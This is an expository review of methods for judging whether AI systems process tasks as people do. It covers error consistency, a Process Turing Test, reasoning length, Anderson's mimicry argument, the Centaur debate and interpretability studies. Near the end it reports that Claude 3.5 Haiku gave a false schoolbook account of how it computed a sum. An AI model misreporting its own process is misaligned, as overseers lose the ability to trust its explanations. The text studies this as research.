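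### Shared mistakes

Two solvers with the same score can fail on different items. *Beyond accuracy* (2020), a study in vision research, introduced error consistency, a measure of how far two solvers' mistakes coincide, to compare people with neural networks that recognise images. The measure is a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the proportion of items that both solvers get right or both get wrong, and c_exp is the proportion expected if their mistakes were unrelated. A κ of 1 means the solvers always agree, and 0 means they agree no more often than expected by chance.

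Suppose two solvers each get 90% of 200 items right. If their mistakes were independent, both would be right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the items and both wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so the expected agreement, c_exp, is 0.82. If the observed agreement, c_obs, is 0.85, κ is 0.03/0.18, or about 0.17. Each solver makes 20 mistakes, and they share 5 of them, compared with the 2 expected by chance. Most of the 85% agreement comes from both solvers usually being right.

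*Beyond accuracy* found that networks and people agreed little more than chance predicts. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) used the same measure, κ, to compare networks' decisions with those that statistical decoders read from recordings of monkeys' brains. The average κ between networks and monkeys was low, at 0.13, but κ between the monkeys themselves was only 0.22.

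The 2025 paper attributes the low values for networks and people at least partly to differences in accuracy. The formula corrects for chance agreement, but unequal accuracy still limits how high κ can go. If one solver gets 90% of the items right and the other 60%, κ can't exceed 0.29, even if the weaker solver misses every item the stronger one misses.

Two solvers can also make the same mistakes because some items are hard. Almost any method of recognising objects will fail on a very blurred photograph, so two solvers that both fail on it needn't have anything else in common. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, gave 120 people and eight language models the start and end of short stories and asked which of two hypotheses better explained what happened in between. People averaged 82.5% on the items that the model DeepSeek-R1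 got right, but 47.8% on those it got wrong.

Arthur argues that such shared errors are evidence against memorisation, since models that had memorised the answers would have scored close to 100%. That seems right, but people could have scored 50% by guessing, so their 47.8% suggests that some of the official answers are doubtful. On those items, a person and a model could make the same "mistake" because both read the story sensibly.

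### The Process Turing Test

Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026) combined many signatures into a "Process Turing Test" in *Process Matters More Than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*. Three of the four authors work for Proof of Human, a human-verification company, so they have a commercial interest in showing that process can separate people from machines.

The researchers gave 30 short tasks to 100 people and kept the data from 97. Three AI agents (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) each did the tasks 50 times, for a total of 150 runs. For each task, the researchers recorded one measure of output, such as accuracy or points, and several process features that psychologists already used. The table gives some examples.

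| Task | What the solver does | Some process features |
|---|---|---|
| Iowa Gambling Task | Picks cards from four decks with different risks | Staying with a deck after a win, leaving it after a loss |
| Stroop | Names the ink colour of a word, such as "red" in blue ink | Accuracy lost when word and ink conflict, slowing after an error |
| Digit span | Repeats a list of digits | Swapped digits, advantage of the first and last positions |
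| Mouselab | Explores a map with the mouse, then chooses a route | How much of the map the solver inspects before moving |
| Delay discounting | Chooses between money now and more money later | How fast a reward loses value with delay, consistency of choices |

The tasks also included CAPTCHAs, the picture puzzles that websites use to keep out automated programs. People and agents did about equally well on these, but clicked on the pictures in different orders.

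On 13 of the 30 tasks, the outputs of people and agents did not differ significantly, and the typical gap was less than a tenth of a standard deviation. For each task, the researchers then trained a classifier to tell human runs from machine runs. They measured its success by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the classifier rates a randomly chosen human run as more human than a randomly chosen machine run. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

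On the 13 matched tasks, the classifiers reached a mean AUC of 0.88 with process features and 0.55 with outputs alone. The researchers had selected these tasks for their similar outputs, so a score near chance was expected from outputs alone. On the other 17 tasks, the classifiers reached 0.87 with process features and 0.80 with outputs. The gap on the matched tasks is less important than the finding that process features worked just as well when the outputs matched.

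Some of the process features are more detailed scores. In a task where the solver predicts the next item in a sequence, the features are the accuracy at each of five levels of difficulty and how steeply accuracy changes between them. The classifier therefore uses the same right and wrong answers as the output measure, but sorted by difficulty. This is a good way to study a process, as BUGGY's analysis of children's subtraction showed, but it means that part of the advantage of "process" over "output" came from recording the output in more detail.

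The interface may also have helped the classifiers. On each trial, an agent received a screenshot and replied with an action, such as the coordinates of a target, which software turned into a click or a key press. People saw continuous motion and moved a mouse. Rmus and colleagues blame the screenshots for the agents' poor results on many tasks with moving images. The interface could also explain differences in features such as the precision of clicks or the smoothness of the cursor's path, which depend more on hands and software than on thinking.

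People and agents did not always receive the same instructions either. In the task with the two rows of tiles, people read that they would lose points for each tile, but the printed prompt for agents doesn't mention this. In the choice between money now and money later, people read that there were no right or wrong answers, while agents had to "reason about the tradeoff". People might well have searched and chosen differently with the agents' instructions. Where the instructions differ, a feature may not mean the same thing for both groups, so the comparison lacks measurement invariance.

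Even with these reservations, an AUC of 0.88 across 13 varied tasks is good evidence that the three agents behaved differently from people with similar scores. It doesn't identify the process the agents used or show that this process was worse. A company can use any reliable difference, including the order of clicks, to keep automated programs off a website, but a tester judging whether a system is intelligent needs a difference that is relevant to intelligence.

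### Signatures as training targets

Rmus and colleagues also trained language models to match the human signatures on three of the tasks. They measured how many standard deviations each model's average on each feature was from the human average. The three commercial agents were between 1.07 and 1.65 away. The trained models came within 0.22 on the tasks they were trained on but were 0.66 away on other tasks, losing most of the gain.

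The training evidently changed the models' behaviour on particular tasks without giving them a general human way of solving problems. A person's limited memory affects every task that relies on memory, even unfamiliar ones, so a machine that had acquired the same limit should show its effects on unfamiliar tasks too. The evidence isn't conclusive, because it comes from only three tasks and people's strategies also vary from task to task.

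A signature is stronger evidence of a human-like process when other processes produce it less often. Suppose 90% of systems with a human-like process would show some signature, but only 10% of other systems would. Observing it multiplies the odds of a human-like process by nine. If training on human behaviour raises the 10% to 60%, the same observation multiplies the odds by only 1.5. This can happen even when nobody has tried to fake the signature, because language models learn from text that contains human mistakes.

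Testers can look for behavioural signatures that a system has had no chance to learn. Rmus and colleagues suggest continually generating new tasks instead of relying on a fixed set. A missing signature is harder to explain away than a matching one, provided the interface would have allowed the signature to appear.

### Reasoning length and response time

Reasoning models are language models that write out intermediate text before they answer, and the length of this text gives testers something like a response time. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025) compared this length with the time people took on the same problems, using seven kinds of reasoning task (*The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, PNAS). They counted the tokens, or words and parts of words, that DeepSeek-R1 wrote before each answer. They counted tokens instead of seconds because a model's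 speed depends largely on its hardware, as MIT News' *The cost of thinking* explains. Pylyshyn disregarded absolute speeds for the same reason.

The model tended to write longer reasoning for problems that took people longer. Within a task, the correlation averaged 0.57, so the length of the reasoning accounted for about a third of the variation in people's times (0.57² ≈ 0.32). Across the averages for the seven tasks, the correlation was 0.97. Arithmetic took the least effort for both people and the model, and puzzles with coloured grids took the most. The 0.97 rests on only seven points, however, and the tasks differ so much that many measures of difficulty would put them in a similar order.

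Problem length explains part of such correlations, because people need time to read. In Arthur's experiment with short stories, the correlation between item length and people's response times was 0.67. After Arthur removed the effect of length, the correlation between people's times and the models' reasoning ranged from 0.23 to 0.55 across seven reasoning models. DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model but was told to think step by step, reached 0.20. This was not significantly below DeepSeek-R1's 0.33, so the relation may not depend on the special training that reasoning models receive.

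PNAS published three critical letters about the study. Ivan Vankov and colleagues told a model to use more or less effort and found almost no change in its accuracy on five of six tasks. They also pointed out that models can write at length about 2 + 2, and suggested that they had learned to be wordy. Yueqing Hu questioned whether the written reasoning reflects the computation that produces the answer, which is the problem of faithfulness. Marin Dujmović compared people and models to birds and cars, whose behaviour can correlate although they work differently. De Varda and colleagues replied that they were defending a regularity in behaviour, not a shared algorithm.

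Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, varied the effort setting of two OpenAI models and found that the models' correlations with people's times hardly changed. They think this makes the correlations less likely to be a coincidence. The argument is weak because the setting barely changed how much the models wrote on arithmetic and had only modest effects elsewhere.

Hu and Wang's results on arithmetic are better evidence. They compared easier and harder sums in four ways, such as sums without a carry and sums with one. In 47 of 48 comparisons, the models wrote more on the harder kind, just as people take longer on it. People were significantly slower on sums with a carry when the numbers were in digits, but not when they were in words. The larger model also wrote significantly more for carries in digits, which general wordiness would not explain.

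Two systems can need more work on the same problems while using different algorithms. A computer that multiplies in binary needs about 3.3 binary digits for each decimal digit, so multiplying two n-digit numbers takes about 11n² products of single binary digits, compared with n² single-digit products for long multiplication in decimal. Both counts grow in proportion to n², so they would be almost perfectly correlated. Such a correlation is good evidence against a process whose work stays constant, such as looking up answers in a table, but it does little to distinguish between two methods that both take more steps on harder problems.

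A system can predict people's response times without working longer on hard problems itself. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, researchers predicted those times from how uncertain the language model Centaur was about each choice. They used Hick's law, which relates response times to the uncertainty of a choice.

Comparing individual attempts can distinguish systems that struggle with the same problems. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, reanalysed the data from the PNAS study and found that on the grid puzzles, models again tended to write more on the puzzles that took people longer. But among people who attempted the same puzzle, those who solved it spent about 27% longer than those who failed, whereas models reasoned for longer on failed attempts.

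The quickest quarter of people's failed attempts had a median of 16 changes to the grid, and the slowest quarter had a median of 79. Wang suggests that some people gave up early while others kept working without success. The data contain only one attempt per model at each puzzle, so the comparison is between models, not between repeated attempts by one model. Wang found a similar pattern in intuitive reasoning. The result for relational reasoning was less clear, and each model made only five to eight errors. A correlation across problems can't reveal this difference, because it depends on what a solver does once a problem turns out to be hard.

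### Anderson's mimicry argument

The psychologist John Anderson raised an objection that applies to all inference from behaviour to process. In the 1970s, psychologists disagreed about whether people store mental images as something like pictures or as abstract statements. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behaviour alone could never settle the matter. An experiment always tests a representation together with the processes that use it, so a theorist who assumes a different representation can predict the same behaviour by also assuming different processes.

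Anderson's proof divides a theory into three operations. E encodes a stimulus S as an internal representation, T transforms the representation, and D turns the result into a response, so the response to S is D(T(E(S))). Now take a rival kind of representation and a function f that translates each state of the original into a different state of the rival, so that f⁻¹ translates back. One can then define the rival's operations as follows:

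- E* = fE: encode the stimulus as before, then translate.
- T* = fTf⁻¹: translate back, transform as before, then translate again.
- D* = Df⁻¹: translate back, then respond as before.

The rival's response to S is Df⁻¹fTf⁻¹fE(S). Each f⁻¹f cancels, leaving D(T(E(S))), so the rival responds to every stimulus exactly as the original does. It also passes through a corresponding state at each step. If each step takes as long as in the original, the rival reproduces the response times as well.

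Anderson compared two models of the letter-rotation experiments. One stores a letter as a grid of filled and empty squares, rotates the grid in small steps until it is upright, and compares it with a stored letter. The other stores statements about the lengths and angles of the letter's lines, and changes the angle of the letter's axis by the same small amount at each step. If a step is 10°, both models need 12 steps for a letter tilted by 120° and 4 for one tilted by 40°. Both models fit Cooper and Shepard's response times equally well.

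The proof works only if a function f relates the states of the rival theories. Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, rejected Anderson's conclusions, partly by disputing that such a function exists. For example, someone who rounds before multiplying and keeps only the rounded numbers represents both 23 × 17 and 22 × 18 as 20 × 20, so no function can recover the original problems. That person must give the same estimate for both, while a schoolchild using long multiplication gets 391 and 396. Behaviour can distinguish the two methods because rounding discards information that long multiplication keeps.

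More data can help even when a theory has a perfect mimic. Anderson pointed out that most theories are not equivalent, and that evidence against one also counts against all its mimics. Evidence from the brain could in principle distinguish pictures from statements, but he thought the evidence available in 1978, mainly on differences between the two hemispheres, was too indirect. Researchers with access to an AI system's internal workings can examine them much more directly.

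Simplicity is another reason to prefer a theory to its mimic. The mimic, T*, can be roundabout, since it may have to translate back, perform the original operation and translate again. If nobody can find a shorter version of T*, the original theory is preferable. Simplicity doesn't decide the case of the rotating letter, because changing an angle is at least as simple as moving every square in a grid.

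Hardware also limits mimicry. A rival process that takes the roundabout route has to perform three operations in the time the original takes for one. Knowing how fast neurons work might rule this out, though Anderson thought too little was known. The constraint is more useful for machines because engineers can measure a computer's speed and memory. Shieber's argument about the size of Blockhead's table relies on a hardware limit of this kind.

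The two models of letter rotation follow the same sequence of steps and differ only in what each step operates on. Anderson accepted that this difference hardly matters at a useful level of abstraction. It matters for Pylyshyn's strong equivalence, which requires the same basic operations, but much less for a tester who is content with a coarser comparison.

Processes with different steps can also mimic each other. Anderson cites James Townsend's 1974 work on whether a process handles items one at a time or all at once. For example, people in Sternberg's experiments may have taken longer over larger memorised sets because they checked one letter at a time, as the results seem to imply, or because they compared all the letters at once while dividing a fixed capacity among them.

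These ambiguities are more serious when a tester compares a person with a machine than when a psychologist compares two people. People have similar brains and learn in similar ways, so two people who show the same signature probably use the same process. A language model runs on different hardware and learns differently, so the same signature is weaker evidence that it uses the same process as a person.

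## Predicting human choices: the dispute over Centaur

A rival process may reproduce people's behaviour in one experiment but not in the next, so a model that predicts behaviour across many experiments looks like better evidence about how people think. The best-known attempt to build such a model is Centaur, which Marcel Binz and colleagues presented in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, July 2025). They say it can predict and simulate behaviour in any experiment that can be described in words. Binz, Akata and colleagues had already made the model and its training data public with their first draft, *Centaur* (2024), so other researchers could test the claim.

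### Ten million choices

Binz and colleagues started with Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, and trained it further on a dataset called Psych-101. They made the dataset by rewriting the records of 160 psychology experiments as text, with one transcript for each participant. Each transcript contains the instructions followed by every trial, for example which slot machine the person chose and how many points they received. Psych-101 covers 60,092 people and 10,681,650 choices, mostly in experiments on learning and decision-making.

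During training, the model predicted each choice from everything earlier in the transcript, and only its errors on the choices counted toward the training loss. The researchers left Llama's original parameters unchanged and added 0.15% as many new ones. Training took about five days on a single graphics processor.

The researchers kept 10% of the participants out of the training data and tested Centaur on them. If a model gives probability p to the choice a person made, its error is −ln p. Guessing evenly between two options gives an error of ln 2, or 0.69. Centaur's error averaged 0.44, equivalent to giving the person's choice a probability of about 64%. The researchers compared it with Llama and with 14 cognitive and statistical models, most of which suit only particular kinds of task. Centaur beat these specialised models in all but one experiment. It also beat Llama on experiments that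 were not in Psych-101.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| The rocket game, retold with magic carpets | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three slot machines instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logic questions like those for law school admission | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

The comparison puts the specialised models at a disadvantage. Psychologists usually fit such a model to each person separately, but here each model had one set of parameters for everybody. For the carpet task and the task with three slot machines, each model used parameters from the most similar experiment in the training data. The task with three machines was also not entirely new to Centaur, because Psych-101 includes games with more than three options.

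The logic questions were a new kind of task for Centaur, but its score on them was unimpressive. The real admission test offers five answers per question. If the experiment did too, a model that gave every answer a 20% chance would score ln 5, or 1.61, slightly better than Centaur.

### A useful predictor or a model of thought?

These results could support two claims. The weaker one is that Centaur is a useful predictor. A psychologist could try out several designs on the model and then run the most promising one on people. Binz recommends this use in O'Grady (2025), *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, a news story for *Science*. It requires only that the model's outputs be right. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) compares Centaur with AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins very well without modelling how they fold.

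The stronger claim is that Centaur has captured how people think. The argument for it is that no model could predict people's choices in so many experiments, including new ones, unless it worked through the tasks roughly as they do. The *Nature* paper does not go that far. It calls Centaur a foundation model of human cognition, but describes turning the model into a unified theory as the next step. Some outside experts were enthusiastic, including the cognitive scientist Russ Poldrack, who told The New York Times, in *Scientists Use A.I. to Mimic the Mind, Warts and All*, that Centaur does the tasks "in a way that's just like a human subject".

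The best support for the stronger claim comes from brain scans. Binz and colleagues used scans of 94 people who each made 300 choices in versions of the rocket game that were new to Centaur. For each person and brain region, they fitted a formula that predicted brain activity from a model's internal activity, and tested it on other scans of the same person. Centaur's internal activity consistently gave better predictions than Llama's. In a second dataset, in which five people read 1,000 sentences, the correlation with brain activity was only 0.007 higher for Centaur than for Llama (95% interval 0.0002 to 0.013).

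Da Pelo and colleagues object that a model and a brain can show related activity simply because both are responding to the same task. This seems right, since any system that tracks which rocket the player chose and whether there was treasure will contain information that helps predict the scans. They make a similar objection about the match between Centaur's uncertainty and people's response times. Centaur's uncertainty is calculated from the same probabilities it learned by predicting choices, so the match provides no separate evidence about how Centaur reaches those probabilities.

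### Prediction without the task

People's choices tend to follow patterns, and a model can use these patterns to make predictions without understanding the task. Suppose a player uses one slot machine for 55 turns and another for the next 45. The rule "same as last time" correctly predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first, even though it ignores the payouts.

*Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* (Xie and Zhu, 2025) found that much of Centaur's advantage comes from patterns of this kind. Centaur beat the specialised models even when the researchers gave it no task. When they instead removed the record of past choices, it did worse than the specialised models on some tasks.

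Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, used the four tasks on which Centaur had predicted people best. In one, players press I to plant a tree or J to reject it, and gradually learn which trees grow well in which garden. Liu and Ding altered the transcripts in three ways:

- They removed the instructions but kept the record of what happened on each trial.
- They replaced the instructions with an order always to output J, whatever else the text contained.
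- They removed everything except the letters the person had pressed.

Without the instructions, Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks. It also beat them on all four with the false instruction, although a model that followed that instruction would have answered J every time and predicted people's choices badly. With only the letters, it beat the specialised models on two tasks. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and does not really understand instructions.

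The false instruction is weaker evidence for this than it seems. Centaur was trained to predict what the person in the transcript does next, and this person had been pressing both keys. A psychologist who read the same transcript would also expect the person to keep ignoring the instruction. Removing the instructions is also inconclusive, because the record of each trial reveals much of the task. For example, it may include the 50 points the player would have gained by planting the tree.

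The test with only the letters is more damaging because it shows that, on two of the tasks, a model can beat the specialised models without any information about trees, gardens or points. Beating them is therefore poor evidence that a model thinks about the task as people do. But Centaur did significantly better with the original transcripts than with any of the altered ones, so it uses some of the other information.

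Binz and colleagues had not answered questions about this study when Live Science published *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who worked on neither study, told the outlet that the broader programme was "not refuted", partly because Liu and Ding tested only four tasks. But he thought they had shifted the burden of proof to Centaur's defenders.

### Small changes in wording

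Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, tested whether models respond to changes that matter to people. They altered the meaning of 30 short descriptions of good or bad behaviour by changing a few words, or sometimes a single letter. In one, a man cut off an elder's beard "to shame him" in the original and "to shave him" in the altered version. Each of 374 people rated either the original or the altered versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). People's average rating of the beard-cutting rose from −2.94 to 0.48.

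Centaur's ratings correlated with people's at 0.99 on the original descriptions, but at only 0.61 on the altered ones. The changes moved people's average ratings by 2.20 points and Centaur's by 1.25. Llama's moved by 1.18, so the extra training on human choices made little difference.

The 0.99 correlation was easier to achieve than it looks, because people rated every original description as clearly good or clearly bad. No average rating fell between −1.9 and 2.4, so a model only had to tell good from bad to get a high correlation. Many of the altered descriptions fell in the middle of the scale, where a model needs finer judgement. The drop to 0.61 may therefore reflect a weakness that the original descriptions had hidden. Centaur was still somewhat sensitive to the changes. GPT-4o-mini's ratings moved by only 0.42 points.

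### Centaur without a human record

In most of the *Nature* tests, Centaur was given a person's earlier choices before it predicted the next one. A stricter test is to let the model play alone and respond to its own earlier choices. The rule "same as last time" would fail this test because it would never switch from the first slot machine.

Binz and colleagues ran this test on three tasks and reported human-like results. In the horizon task, players choose between two slot machines, with either one or six free choices. Centaur earned an average of 54.1 points, close to people's 52.8, and explored uncertain options about as much as they did. In the rocket game, Centaur planned ahead in some runs, repeated previously rewarded choices in others, and mixed the two in others still, a range of strategies also seen among people.

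Namazova and colleagues got a different result on the horizon task. People explore more when they have six choices left, since they can still use what they learn, but Centaur did not show this effect. The two teams may disagree partly because they measured different things. A player who explores the same amount throughout can match people's average without showing the pattern the task was designed to reveal.

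Centaur also did poorly in a game where the better of two slot machines became the worse one after 50 turns, and in some runs it never switched. Llama predicted choices in this game less accurately than Centaur, but when it played the game itself, it adapted more like the reference data. Those data came from a simple learning model rather than from people. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, which was not in Centaur's training data, Centaur made far more errors than people did, both by sticking with an old rule and by abandoning a correct one.

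These failures also count against the weaker claim. Someone trying out a new experiment has no human record to give the model, so good predictions from such records do not show that Centaur can replace participants. Even so, Centaur may be closer to people than other systems are. Richardson and colleagues report that the Process Turing Test researchers found that Centaur behaved more like people than leading AI agents did, but could still be told apart from them.

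### Human limits

The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues tested whether Centaur shares human limitations. According to O'Grady's story, it could recall up to 256 digits, whereas people usually manage about seven. In a test of reaction time, they could prompt it to respond in one millisecond, which no person could do.

The digit test is better evidence than the one-millisecond response, which may show only that Centaur follows unrealistic prompts, since written text can include any reaction time. A model without people's memory limit must perform tasks that strain memory differently from people. Richardson and colleagues call Centaur at most weakly equivalent to people. By Pylyshyn's definition, even this is too generous if it covers every task, because Centaur and a person would give different outputs when given 100 digits to recall.

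If Centaur were trained on enough transcripts of people failing to recall more than seven digits, it would presumably learn to fail in the same way. But Bowers and colleagues (2025) argue in *Centaur: A model without a theory* that even a model that behaved like people in such tests would not necessarily explain anything. A theory of memory should explain why people recall seven digits and not 256, whereas a model trained on transcripts would have learned either number equally well.

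*Not Even Wrong* (2025) extends this objection to any behaviour with statistical regularities, including behaviour that is not human. Binz and colleagues report that Centaur predicted human players in economic games with 64% accuracy, but an artificial player with only 35%. People perform similarly in the same experiment, which is some evidence that Centaur resembles them. But this does not answer the objection, because the objection is about what the same method could have learned from different data.

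### Fitting people with other systems

Da Pelo and colleagues, who gave Centaur a low score for human-like mechanisms, also tried to match its accuracy without training a model on human choices. They gave five general-purpose language models a document about the rewards in the rocket game and compared the models' answers with 300 human decisions. The errors ranged from 0.54 for Llama 4 Maverick to 0.58 for DeepSeek-R1. Centaur's published error was 0.51, and the specialised model's was 0.61.

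The document included the reward on the current trial. When Da Pelo and colleagues removed this information, the error rose to 0.67 for Llama 4 Maverick and 0.69 for GPT-5.1, about the same as guessing. The models' success therefore depended heavily on information about the outcome, so the comparison with Centaur is unfair and doesn't show that systems built quite differently from the human mind can predict people nearly as well. Da Pelo and colleagues also estimated each of the two models' probabilities by asking the same question 150 times, whereas Centaur's probabilities came directly from the model.

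Liu and Ding's letters-only test supports the general point better, because a system with no information about the task cannot be reasoning about it as people do.

### CogGym

Each of Centaur's critics tested only a few tasks. *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) compared people with 50 language models on 258 experiments from 100 papers. Its large team includes Eric Schulz, who helped create Centaur, and Jian-Qiao Zhu, who has criticized it.

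The experiments involve common-sense judgments, such as who is to blame when several people contributed to a bad outcome. Many of the questions have no correct answer, so CogGym measures whether a model answers as people do under the same conditions. It does not cover response times. The models get the instructions and materials but not a participant's earlier answers, which should prevent them from continuing that person's pattern of choices.

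Wu and colleagues used the squared correlation, R², to measure how closely each model's average answers followed people's. They also compared the average answers of two halves of the human sample to estimate how well a perfect model could do.

| Materials | Best model's R² | R² between halves of the human sample |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Video | 0.43 | 0.92 |

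Larger and newer models matched people better, but this match improved much more slowly than their scores on science, mathematics and coding benchmarks. The models date from April 2024 to April 2026, so more recent ones may have narrowed the gap.

R² can miss some differences between models' answers and people's. A model that rated everyone in a story 20 points more blameworthy than people did would still score 1, so Wu and colleagues also compared the full distributions of answers. Because models give nearly the same answer each time, the researchers asked them to state how the answers should be distributed. A model that does this well can describe how people disagree, but its own answers may not vary in the same way.

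### Two models with the same fit

Measuring how well a model fits human data is most useful when there is no right answer to score. In one experiment that Binz and colleagues studied, people chose between two products after seeing which of four experts had rated each one positively. Some experts were more reliable than others. From the data, DeepSeek-R1 generated the hypothesis that people choose the product with more positive ratings, and follow the most reliable expert if there is a tie.

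Binz and colleagues scored this rule with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), a measure of misfit that penalises extra parameters, so lower is better. The rule scored 181.7 and Centaur 72.5. They then looked at choices that Centaur had predicted but the rule had not. In these cases, people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert favoured it. The researchers replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two considerations, and the AIC fell to 71.7. They seem to have improved the rule using the same choices on which they scored it, so it still needs testing on new people.

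Centaur's predictions were useful here because they showed the researchers which choices their explanation had missed. The new rule, a short formula that a person could plausibly follow, fit the data as well as Centaur, a network with 70 billion parameters. But their scores can't show whether Centaur weighs the experts in the same way as the formula. To find out, a researcher would have to test both on problems where their predictions might differ, or examine what happens inside the network.

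## Looking inside the model and at its written reasoning

A researcher can record every number inside a language model as it answers a question, change some of them, and run the model again on the same question. Studying how networks work in this way is called mechanistic interpretability, and psychologists can't do the same with people. Anderson argued that behaviour alone can't separate a theory from a rival that mimics it, but two systems that behave alike may respond differently when a researcher changes their internal workings.

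In an internal test of process, the researcher first looks for a candidate mechanism, meaning a set of the model's internal parts and a hypothesis about what each contributes to the answer. The researcher then changes one of the parts and checks whether the output changes as the hypothesis predicts.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) reports such tests on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin". It might first identify the state as Texas, or it might have memorised a similar sentence.

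Single neurons in a network often respond to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a second network to imitate the first, using 30 million parts called "features", which are mostly inactive and often respond to one recognisable thing. They then traced which features influenced which. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capital cities to produce "Austin". A shortcut operated alongside this two-step route.

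The researchers then suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated the California features they had found using a sentence about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence for the two-step route, because a memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not explain why the model named California's capital.

### Decoding is not enough

Many studies of networks stop after finding information inside them, usually with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property of the input from the network's internal activity. Suppose a network that is adding 36 and 59 stores the last digits, 6 and 9. A flexible enough probe could learn to calculate the last digit of their product (4, because 6 × 9 = 54), even though the network never multiplied them.

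Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, notes that early work largely took it for granted that a model uses whatever a probe finds. Elazar and colleagues proposed a stricter test in *Amnesic Probing* (2020), which removes the information and observes what happens to the model's behaviour. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) sets out the test as four questions. If the researcher wants to know whether a model uses grammar to predict the next word, they are:

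1. Does the model's internal activity contain grammatical information?
2. Does the model predict words less well without this information?
3. Does it lose more accuracy than when the researcher removes the same amount of random information?
4. Does putting the grammatical information back restore most of the accuracy?

The third question matters because removing almost anything from a network may damage it.

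Interpretability methods can seem to explain a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from an experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "activity" that seemed to predict the people's emotions. The paper's own example uses BERT, a language model, with random parameters. A probe could still tell positive from negative film reviews with some success, presumably because random processing preserves some information about the words. The paper recommends also running every analysis on a randomised copy of the network to see how much of a result depends on training.

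Changing a model's output by altering its internal activity does not always explain how the model produces that output. Researchers can take a model's average internal activity on requests it refuses, subtract the average on requests it accepts, and add the difference to the model's activity to influence how often it refuses. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, accept this as evidence that the activity influences refusal, but not as an explanation of how the model decides what to refuse. The Texas experiment is more informative because the hypothesis predicted one particular new answer.

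A part of a network can contribute to an answer even if removing it doesn't change that answer. Networks often have several routes to the same answer, and when a researcher blocks one, another may compensate.

### How one model adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along separate, parallel paths. One path estimates the sum's rough size, using features that respond to a number near 36 and a number near 60, and then to a sum near 92. Another path computes the last digit, using features that respond to a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9, and then to a sum ending in 5.

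The two results together determine the answer, because 95 is the only number ending in 5 that is within 4 of 92. The rough path can therefore be wrong by up to 4 without affecting the answer. Like many people, the model has memorised the sums of single digits, but the researchers found no step equivalent to carrying a 1.

*Circuit Tracing*, a companion paper in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, describes an experiment that reversed the activity of the features for the final 6 in 36. This suppressed the last-digit path but left the rough path mostly intact, and the model answered 98. The result looks like the tens digit of the original answer followed by the last digit of 9 + 9 = 18. By the same reasoning, reversing the features for the final 9 should give 92, since 6 + 6 = 12, but the model answered 91. These results support the division into two paths better than they support any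 exact account of how the last-digit path works.

The features for pairs such as 6 and 9 are a consequence of the network's basic operations. A feature adds up a contribution from each input and becomes active if the total is above zero. A single feature therefore can't detect all the pairs of digits that sum to 5 without also responding to other sums. Its totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 would together equal its totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because both use the same four contributions. If the first two totals are positive, at least one of the other two must be positive as well, so the feature would also respond to a sum of 4 or 6. The network needs an intermediate step, and features for particular pairs of digits provide it. Pylyshyn's strong equivalence requires the model and the person to use the same basic operations, so a tester would need separate evidence that people's recall of 6 + 9 works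 under the same constraint.

The model also uses the last-digit path when the text requires addition but doesn't contain a written sum. The feature for 6 and 9 was also active when the model predicted the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. A model that had only memorised the answers to written sums would probably not behave like this.

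### The model's account of its method

When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got 95, it gave the schoolbook explanation that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The researchers traced the answer again within this conversation and found the same two paths. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add by a different process.

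The false explanation is not evidence against the model's ability to add, because it came after the answer and played no part in producing it. The method also seems acceptable for two-digit sums, because it computes answers instead of retrieving them whole and uses the sizes and digits that make an answer correct. It would not extend easily to long numbers, because the rough path must still come within 5 of the true sum. That allows an error of about 5% when the sum is 95 but only one part in 200,000 when it is a million. A model that reliably adds long numbers must have additional mechanisms, such as paths for the middle digits.

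The false explanation does count against the model's metacognition, which includes knowledge of one's own thinking. Burnell and colleagues list metacognition among the basic faculties of intelligence. One false report about arithmetic is weak evidence about the faculty as a whole, but a test of metacognition should collect evidence of this kind.

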